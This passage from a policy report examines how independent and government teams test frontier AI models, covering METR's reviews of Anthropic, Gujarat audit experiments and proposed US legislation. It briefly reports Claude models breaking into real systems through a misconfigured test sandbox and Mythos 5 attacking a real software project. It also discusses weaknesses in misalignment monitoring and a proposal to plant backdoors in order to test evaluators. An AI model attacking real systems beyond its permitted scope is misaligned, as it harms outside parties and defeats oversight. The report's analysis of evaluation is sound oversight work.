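Developers also choose most of their private testers. The Federation of American Scientists goes further in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), saying that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. That overlooks the government teams but fairly describes much of the private market. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria exclude the most obvious conflicts,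 but Anthropic decides who meets them.

An outside tester who needs the developer's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison fails because Anthropic can revoke the access at any time, whereas a bank can't expel its regulator. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for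 accountants.

The point about access is hard to dispute, and it also applies to UK AISI. It is less clear how much the social ties matter. The field is so small that almost anyone who understands frontier models knows people who build them, so a government that only accepted testers without such ties would get less competent ones.

Secrecy makes all of these problems harder to detect. If a partner keeps its questions and transcripts private, outsiders can't tell a careful test from a lenient one. But sharing the material more widely is also risky. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a government has to consider a partner's security before it hands over held-out tests.

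Finally, the client may be unable to check the work, or may not think to. Anthropic traced all four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems to tests from a single evaluation partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic has far more engineers than any government team, and it still missed the fault for months. Someone had to test the environment to catch it. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not have prevented the fault, because it could happen without anyone having a bad motive.

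### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows how much an invited reviewer can find out and how much the terms of access matter. In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It gives METR fuller versions of these reports to criticise.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, ran no new tests, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and gave less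 weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers were much less confident in the evidence than in the conclusion. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and thought after seeing them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring and unable to find out why.

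Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions after its comments. That is reassuring, but a veto can influence reviewers even if it is never used, because they know about it while they write.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and kept no veto over their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic could remove only non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and METR could disclose any removal and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. With this fuller access, METR again agreed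 that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

An earlier review shows that METR does check details. METR (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" when it summarised how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR also objected to the survey's small sample and wording. METR would probably have rejected the claim that the risk from automated research was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own evaluations. METR published its original review beside the updated one so readers could see what had changed.

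In all three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its main conclusion, possibly because the risk was low each time. The reviews are good evidence that METR will embarrass a company over its methods, but they can't show what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release and the company disagreed.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system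 and left the rest under the usual one.

The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
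- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The fee mattered because the old price was too low to cover honest work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the usual cost of making three visits and analysing the samples. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported.

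Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, which let them compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports that a reading met the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Audit readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

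*"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The 5% is the old rate minus the measured effect of 23 percentage points.*

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The new system didn't end false reporting, since auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. But better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where they had no reason to please the owner.

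Average pollution from the plants also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. Most of the measurable improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's tendency to save its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The regulator had real power over them, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants.

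Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

Gujarat already licensed its auditors, but this did little good while the plant still chose and paid the auditor and hardly anyone checked the readings. The rules required audit teams to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report.

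### What could carry over to AI testing

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. When UK AISI hires Deloitte, the institute chooses and pays the firm, so the developer has no direct power over it. The Gujarat results are more worrying for reviews that developers commission, especially if a government with few staff relies on those reviews instead of running its own tests. Any central fund would also have to cover the full cost of proper elicitation, because a lower fixed fee would again reward testers for skipping work.

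Random assignment is harder in AI testing because only a few organisations can judge a model's knowledge of virology, and some of them already work for developers. In the experiment's first year, by contrast, 42 auditing firms were active and more wanted to join than the researchers needed. An agency could still draw lots among the qualified organisations or rotate them, which would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one even if there were only three to choose from.

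Back-checks may work better for AI than they did for pollution in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact version of a model available for a second team. To repeat the test, that team would also need the partner's prompts, tools and settings. This method suits red-teaming less well, because repeating a failed attack proves little, so a second team would have to look for attacks of its own.

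Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that could help here, in which the client secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An agency could plant a hidden backdoor in an open-weight model, mix that model with ordinary ones and ask a partner to test them all. If the partner missed the backdoor, the agency would learn of a weakness that no declaration of interests could reveal. The agency would need someone who can build a realistic fault, but it wouldn't need access to a developer's secrets.

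The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI testing. Plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could punish them. Of the three main testing teams, only the EU AI Office could punish a developer. In Britain and America, more accurate findings would change developers' behaviour only through embarrassment, pressure from customers or the government's other powers.

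### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Even an agency with legal powers and many engineers can delegate badly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, authorises some manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, the transportation committee of the House of Representatives investigated how the FAA had approved the aircraft.

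The House Transportation Committee (2020) identified "inherent conflicts of interest" among these authorised representatives in its preliminary findings. They acted for the FAA while working for Boeing, where pressure to keep up production was strong. According to Business Jet Traveler, the final report documented several cases where representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In some cases, a representative raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough.

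The committee also blamed the regulator. Its final report described the FAA's oversight as "grossly insufficient", according to the House Transportation Committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so politics may have influenced its harsher wording, but it describes specific failures to pass on information.

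Boeing's representatives had a more direct conflict of interest than most AI evaluation partners because Boeing paid their salaries while they checked its work. They were more like a developer's internal safety team than a firm like Deloitte. Still, an outside tester who reports a weakness only to the developer could also leave the government agency uninformed. A government can reduce that risk by requiring partners to send serious findings to the agency and the developer at the same time.

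A separate problem is that FAA managers sided with the manufacturer over agency experts who understood the aircraft and had reached their own conclusions. Hiring more evaluators would not solve that problem at an AI agency whose leaders came under pressure from companies or politicians.

### Remedies

The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 comes closest to the Gujarat system. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies to pay the auditors, and assign audits as a neutral go-between. The federal government would oversee the auditing firms. The federation prefers this to direct testing by an independent agency partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have made such agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise.

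The clearinghouse's main weakness is that its fees are opt-in. A developer that expected a bad audit could stay out, as it could with a voluntary leaderboard. If the largest developers refused to join, the clearinghouse would lose both their models and their fees. The federation's four main recommendations also don't include routine back-checks, although government oversight of the firms could provide them.

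The draft Great American AI Act would make audits compulsory for every AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each of these developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by CAISI. The organisation would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework reduced catastrophic risk enough. The developer would have to give the organisation sufficient access, and the organisation would report to CAISI. CAISI could revoke a licence for a serious failure of independence or for obsolete methods. The audits would take place twice a year, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

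The sponsors argue that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Such organisations can pay market salaries and would be exempt from a federal hiring freeze. Fathom, which helped to develop the model, argues in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner) that the public now depends almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. Fathom has an interest in promoting its own idea, but compulsory access would improve on invitations that a company can withdraw.

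The developer would hire its own auditor, so unless CAISI wrote rules to prevent it, a company could look for the most lenient licensed firm and replace one that proved too strict. Gujarat had almost the same combination of certificates, penalties and auditors chosen by their clients. But under the draft, CAISI would have only a handful of large developers to watch, whereas Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and gave the audits only a formal review. State attorneys general could also ask to receive every audit report, which would make a weak one harder to hide.

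The draft would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Small firms might otherwise refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity would also remove a financial reason for auditors to be careful, so the draft would have to rely on the threat of losing their licence. Transformer also points out that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

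Evaluators can disclose the conditions of their work without a new law. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. A government could ask every partner for a similar statement, covering who paid, what the testers saw, who could block publication and what changed after the developer's comments. This would cost almost nothing and help readers judge a finding, although a partner could still be biased by a conflict of interest it had disclosed.

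Replication by the agency is the strongest check, but it takes the most staff. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten large developers are each audited twice a year, and each audit takes five people eight weeks. Repeating all 20 audits would take 800 person-weeks, or about 18 full-time staff. Repeating a random fifth would take about four staff. The agency would also need about four if it reviewed the reports instead of repeating audits, at six person-weeks per report, and spent another 60 person-weeks a year accrediting firms.

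| | Who pays | Who assigns the tester | Who audits the auditor | Government staff in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a common fund | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under federal oversight | About 4, or 8 with back-checks |
| Licensed verification organisations | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | CAISI, through the licence | About 4, or 8 with back-checks |
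| Evaluators' own disclosure | Funders or clients | Usually the developer or client | Readers and other evaluators | Almost none |
| Replication by the agency | Taxpayers | The agency | The agency; allied institutes can check the agency | About 18 for every audit, 4 for a fifth |

Licensing with back-checks would occupy almost a third of the American center's roughly 26 technical staff, and full replication would occupy more than two-thirds. These estimates are probably low, since METR has six people inside a single company. The draft Act allows for the extra staffing by adding fees from developers and auditors to the center's $100 million a year and permitting salaries above the normal federal scale. Without the extra money, the center would have to take evaluators off testing to supervise private auditors.

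The cheapest way to improve the draft would be to let CAISI choose each developer's auditor from the licensed list. The developer could still pay, through a common fund at a fixed rate, and the choice would take officials very little time. Back-checks would cost more, but an agency could start with a few, chosen at random so that auditors wouldn't know in advance which of their audits would be repeated.

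## Who can limit what a government team tests and publishes?

A developer can limit what a government team tests by withholding a model, and the team's own government can stop it from publishing a report. In 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from UK AISI, and the Trump administration stopped the American center from publishing its assessments. A bigger staff would let a team run more tests, read more transcripts and check more of its partners' work, but it would not remove either limit.

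### Anthropic and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and offered it only to approved partners. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that American organisations got access but UK AISI did not, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and specialises in cybersecurity and life sciences, so it is the kind of model the institute most needs to test.

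Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access, Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). It did not explain why it had excluded the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), it also did not link the decision to the July incident in which its Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project during UK AISI's tests.

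The British government avoided a public quarrel. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

### The White House request

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were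 secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or American agencies had already finished with Astra. The administration had controlled access to models before. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

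OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the September request, so neither has confirmed that it was the reason for withholding a model. The request is still a more plausible explanation than Anthropic punishing UK AISI for its findings in July, because Anthropic later published its own assessment of the same incident. It would have had little reason to do that if it had wanted to keep the incident quiet.

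*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered three models the companies launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The American center and UK AISI have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, but it did not prevent this.

The dispute lasted about six weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, although the White House and the companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said UK AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must "be clear-eyed about the permanence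 of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). UK AISI published more findings from pre-deployment tests in December, so the testing seems to have continued.

Narayan's caution is justified because the institute's legal position has not changed. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the institute's access "a system of patronage" that depends on American companies and now perhaps on the American government. The companies' goodwill may be more reliable than the government's. OpenAI gave the institute early access to Astra although no law required it, whereas a single White House office put two developers' models in doubt at once.

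### How far staff can make up for poor access

More staff can partly make up for a short access period. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes 200 person-days and the developer gives the testers ten days with the model. A team of five could do a quarter of the work. A team of 20 could in theory finish it, but in practice would do somewhat less because some steps have to wait for others.

A large team can also catch up faster after a public release. UK AISI could test Opus 5.5 as soon as the public could buy access. The developer could no longer fix problems before release, and the public version's safeguards would make the model's full ability harder to measure, but officials would soon have some findings.

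Anthropic did not release Mythos 5.1 to the public, so UK AISI could not have tested it without permission, however many evaluators it had. Such restricted releases may become more common for the models with the most dangerous abilities, since both the companies and the American government now use them. If they do, government teams will need permission to test the models that matter most to them.

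### Developers as suppliers

Developers also provide governments with computing, model access and technical help. On 24 October, less than two weeks after the access dispute ended, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

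Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the £200 million is cash. The lab can spend each company's model credits only on that company's products, at prices the company sets. A £1 credit probably costs the company less than £1 to honour, so the £200 million overstates what the two companies are giving up. It may still be a fair measure of what the lab would have to pay if they withdrew.

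The lab will be an independent nonprofit that works on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. UK AISI is a separate body, and its extra funding in the same package is public money, so developers are not paying for tests of their own models under this arrangement.

The lab could still affect testing indirectly. Up to two-thirds of its announced support comes from two companies whose models UK AISI evaluates, which gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with them. A minister might worry that a harsh report would put the credits at risk, even if neither company had made a threat. The lab could also draw some specialists away from testing. It will recruit technical specialists "similar to the AI Security Institute", in the Cabinet Office's words, and people who understand both biology and AI are already scarce.

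UK AISI has so far shown no sign of becoming more lenient. Despite the access dispute and Anthropic's coming contribution, it published the unfavourable report on Mythos 5 by Järviniemi and colleagues on 23 October, the day before the government announced the lab. But this is only one case, and the institute had already made the incident public in August, so withholding the follow-up would have done little to protect Anthropic.

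UK AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, is closer to the institute's own work. It provides for shared access to models and data, and for joint publications on subjects such as how to monitor a model's reasoning. The institute gains access it could not demand. But both sides must agree on the wording of a joint paper, so it is a poor place to criticise the developer's models. The agreement is therefore more useful for improving methods than for judging whether a particular Google model is safe.

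### The halt in American reports

In the United States, the government itself has been the main limit on what the public learns. The dates come from Transformer, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, and NIST's publications.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The Commerce Department removes a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft |
| June | The administration stops the center from publishing its model assessments |
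| 23 July | The center and UK AISI publish their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 |
| August | Congress starts asking why the reports have stopped |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that a White House office wants its officials to report there informally |
| 24 November | NIST publishes draft guidance on uplift studies |

The Commerce Department gave no reason for removing the section on the agreements. The agreements may well still be in effect, since Transformer reported that the center was still testing frontier models in July. But outsiders can no longer read the department's description of them.

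The July assessment of Kimi K3 seems to contradict the reported halt, and NIST's list of the center's news also includes an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The June order may have applied only to American models, or the administration may decide case by case and have approved only reports on Chinese ones. Alternatively, the order may have lapsed after a few weeks, and the Associated Press may have described a later pause. The first explanation fits better because members of Congress sent their questions after the Kimi K3 report, so they were presumably asking about models other than the Chinese ones. In either case, the halt did not cover guidance on methods.

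The center last published an assessment of an American model in late 2024, about a year and a half before the June order, so the halt explains only part of the gap in publication. Something else must have kept the results private before the order, such as the terms of the center's agreements with developers or a decision by its own leaders. Lifting the order might therefore not lead to any reports on American models.

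### The case for secrecy

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. The best argument for secrecy is probably the one the American official gave in September for testing models first, that defenders need time to secure their systems. A report that a new model can break into a common kind of network would show criminals which model to use and what to try. This argument is stronger for the leading American models than for weaker Chinese ones that anyone can download and test, so it could explain the pattern of publication without any political motive. But a wish to publicise the faults of Chinese models and protect American companies would produce the same pattern.

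The need for time justifies delaying publication or leaving out details, but not withholding findings permanently. UK AISI released findings on the first Mythos within six days of its announcement. An agency could at least publish the name of each model it tested, the risks it covered, how long it worked and its general conclusion. This would let the public know whether a model had been tested while revealing very little to attackers.

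The Associated Press compares the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The comparison works for general conclusions but not for technical details, because the details of an AI test could help someone do harm, a risk that crash-test data doesn't carry.

Secrecy in Washington matters more if other governments can't test the same models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September, British officials and others feared that only Washington would review frontier AI. Concern was also growing about how little the administration had disclosed about its own AI security framework. If only Washington reviewed new American models and it disclosed little, the only independent information about them would come from private evaluators whom the developer had invited.

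### Reporting to the White House

The center belongs to the Commerce Department, but by November a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally, according to two former government officials cited by the Associated Press. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House could politicise the center's decisions, and that its findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closely with the president's staff could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

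Some evidence supports the argument about influence. The center seems to have tested one of the two models, Mythos and Fable, only days before the administration blocked them in June, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that the center's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the outcome, and describes a struggle between people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. Direct access to the White House might have given the evaluations more effect, but extra evaluators would not have.

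Britain's experience also suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute has continued to release findings that embarrass developers. But it has no special legal protection. It can publish because ministers allow it to, and a future government could stop it.

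The informality of the American arrangement is the greater concern. A formal rule requiring the center to send its findings to the White House could also set a deadline for comments and forbid changes to the conclusions. Under an informal arrangement, outsiders can't tell who asked for a change or whether a report has been waiting for months. The center also hasn't received the promised money. Its allocation was still $10 million in November.

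### Answering to legislatures

Legislators can ask why a team has not tested a model or published a result, but they may have trouble getting an answer. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain about a delayed meeting. The committee had requested the meeting in July as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. The institute confirmed the request only in September and proposed a date during the recess for party conferences, when members would be away. Byrne (2026) called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a date when Parliament was sitting and a reply by 15 September.

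The letter is about scheduling, so it is not evidence that UK AISI was hiding findings. The institute was also busy that summer with the aftermath of the July incident. Still, two months is a long time to keep a parliamentary committee waiting, especially for a body whose access and methods are largely confidential. A few more staff would solve this problem, since they could handle requests from Parliament while evaluators continued testing.

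Staff would help less with the questions members of Parliament asked two days later. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report that Anthropic had withheld its model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also make people safer. The Press Association's account of the exchange gives no reason why the institute had lost access. The government may not have known the reason, or may not have wanted to publicly discuss a negotiation with Washington.

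### Laws that could change this

American legislators have proposed several remedies, and the EU can already demand access to models. The simplest proposal is to write the American center into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do. Transformer expects that this would help protect the center from political pressure and attract recruits. But the center would mostly continue its current work, and its access to models would still be voluntary. With the $20 million a year in the bill, it could employ about 44 people.

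The draft Great American AI Act would move the center out of NIST and make it a separate part of the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of such a move. Some legislators have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, State or War instead, partly because the Commerce Department's task of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department also has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

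Moving the center would not by itself protect its reports, because the president could give the same order to any of these departments. The center would also need its own recruiters, lawyers and administrators for work that NIST now does, and they might take up five or ten of its 25 to 45 posts.

Three other proposals would go further and make testing part of regulation. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in December 2026. None of them is law. They differ in ways that affect how many evaluators the government would need:

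- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials would therefore have to justify each decision to block a model on its own facts, which would take lawyers as well as evaluators.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the office would have to finish its tests before each release.
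- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Compulsory approval would make a staff shortage much more serious. If each approval took six people four weeks, thirty models a year would take 720 person-weeks, or about 16 full-time staff, which seems manageable. But Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on a single day in September, and testing three at once would take 18 of the roughly 26 technical staff at the American center. If a fourth model arrived, the office would have to delay it or test it less thoroughly, and a developer losing sales every week would press for a quick approval.

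Placing evaluators inside companies would take even more people. METR has six people with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Placing six at each of ten developers would take 60 people, more than the American center's whole staff. These evaluators would see far more than testers who only send prompts to a finished model, but they might come to identify with the company where they worked.

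| Remedy | What would change | Staff it would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The center would have a legal basis; access would stay voluntary | About 44 in total |
| Moving the center out of NIST | It would have a new place in government; access would stay voluntary | Five to ten extra support staff |
| FRONTIER Act | Government could block dangerous models | About 165 to 190, plus lawyers |
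| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before release | The same, with at least 18 testers free in busy weeks |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators would work inside developers | The same, plus about 60 in companies |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The European Commission can demand access and fine companies that refuse | At least 160 by 2030, compared with just over 40 in the safety unit now |

*The figures for the move and the three regulatory proposals are rough estimates. They use IFP's "equipped" center as a starting point for the regulator's basic staff. The EU figure is Pour Demain's recommendation.*

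Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph.

Even so, these powers would not let the office routinely test every model before release. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are insufficient or when the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, and it may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it will act slowly. It opened proceedings against several platforms soon after the Digital Services Act began to apply to them, but none of those cases led to a fine within the first year.

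The EU's powers also depend on a company wanting to sell its model in Europe, so they would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1 in September, when only American organisations could use it. A British law would have the same weakness. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the American government forbade the developer to share the model, the developer would have to stay out of the British market or break American law. Britain would therefore still need an agreement with the American government, however many evaluators it had.

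Publication would be easier to fix. Congress could require the center to publish a short summary of every model it tests within a fixed period, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. If each summary took one person two weeks, 12 models a year would take that person about half the year, which the center could do even on its current budget.
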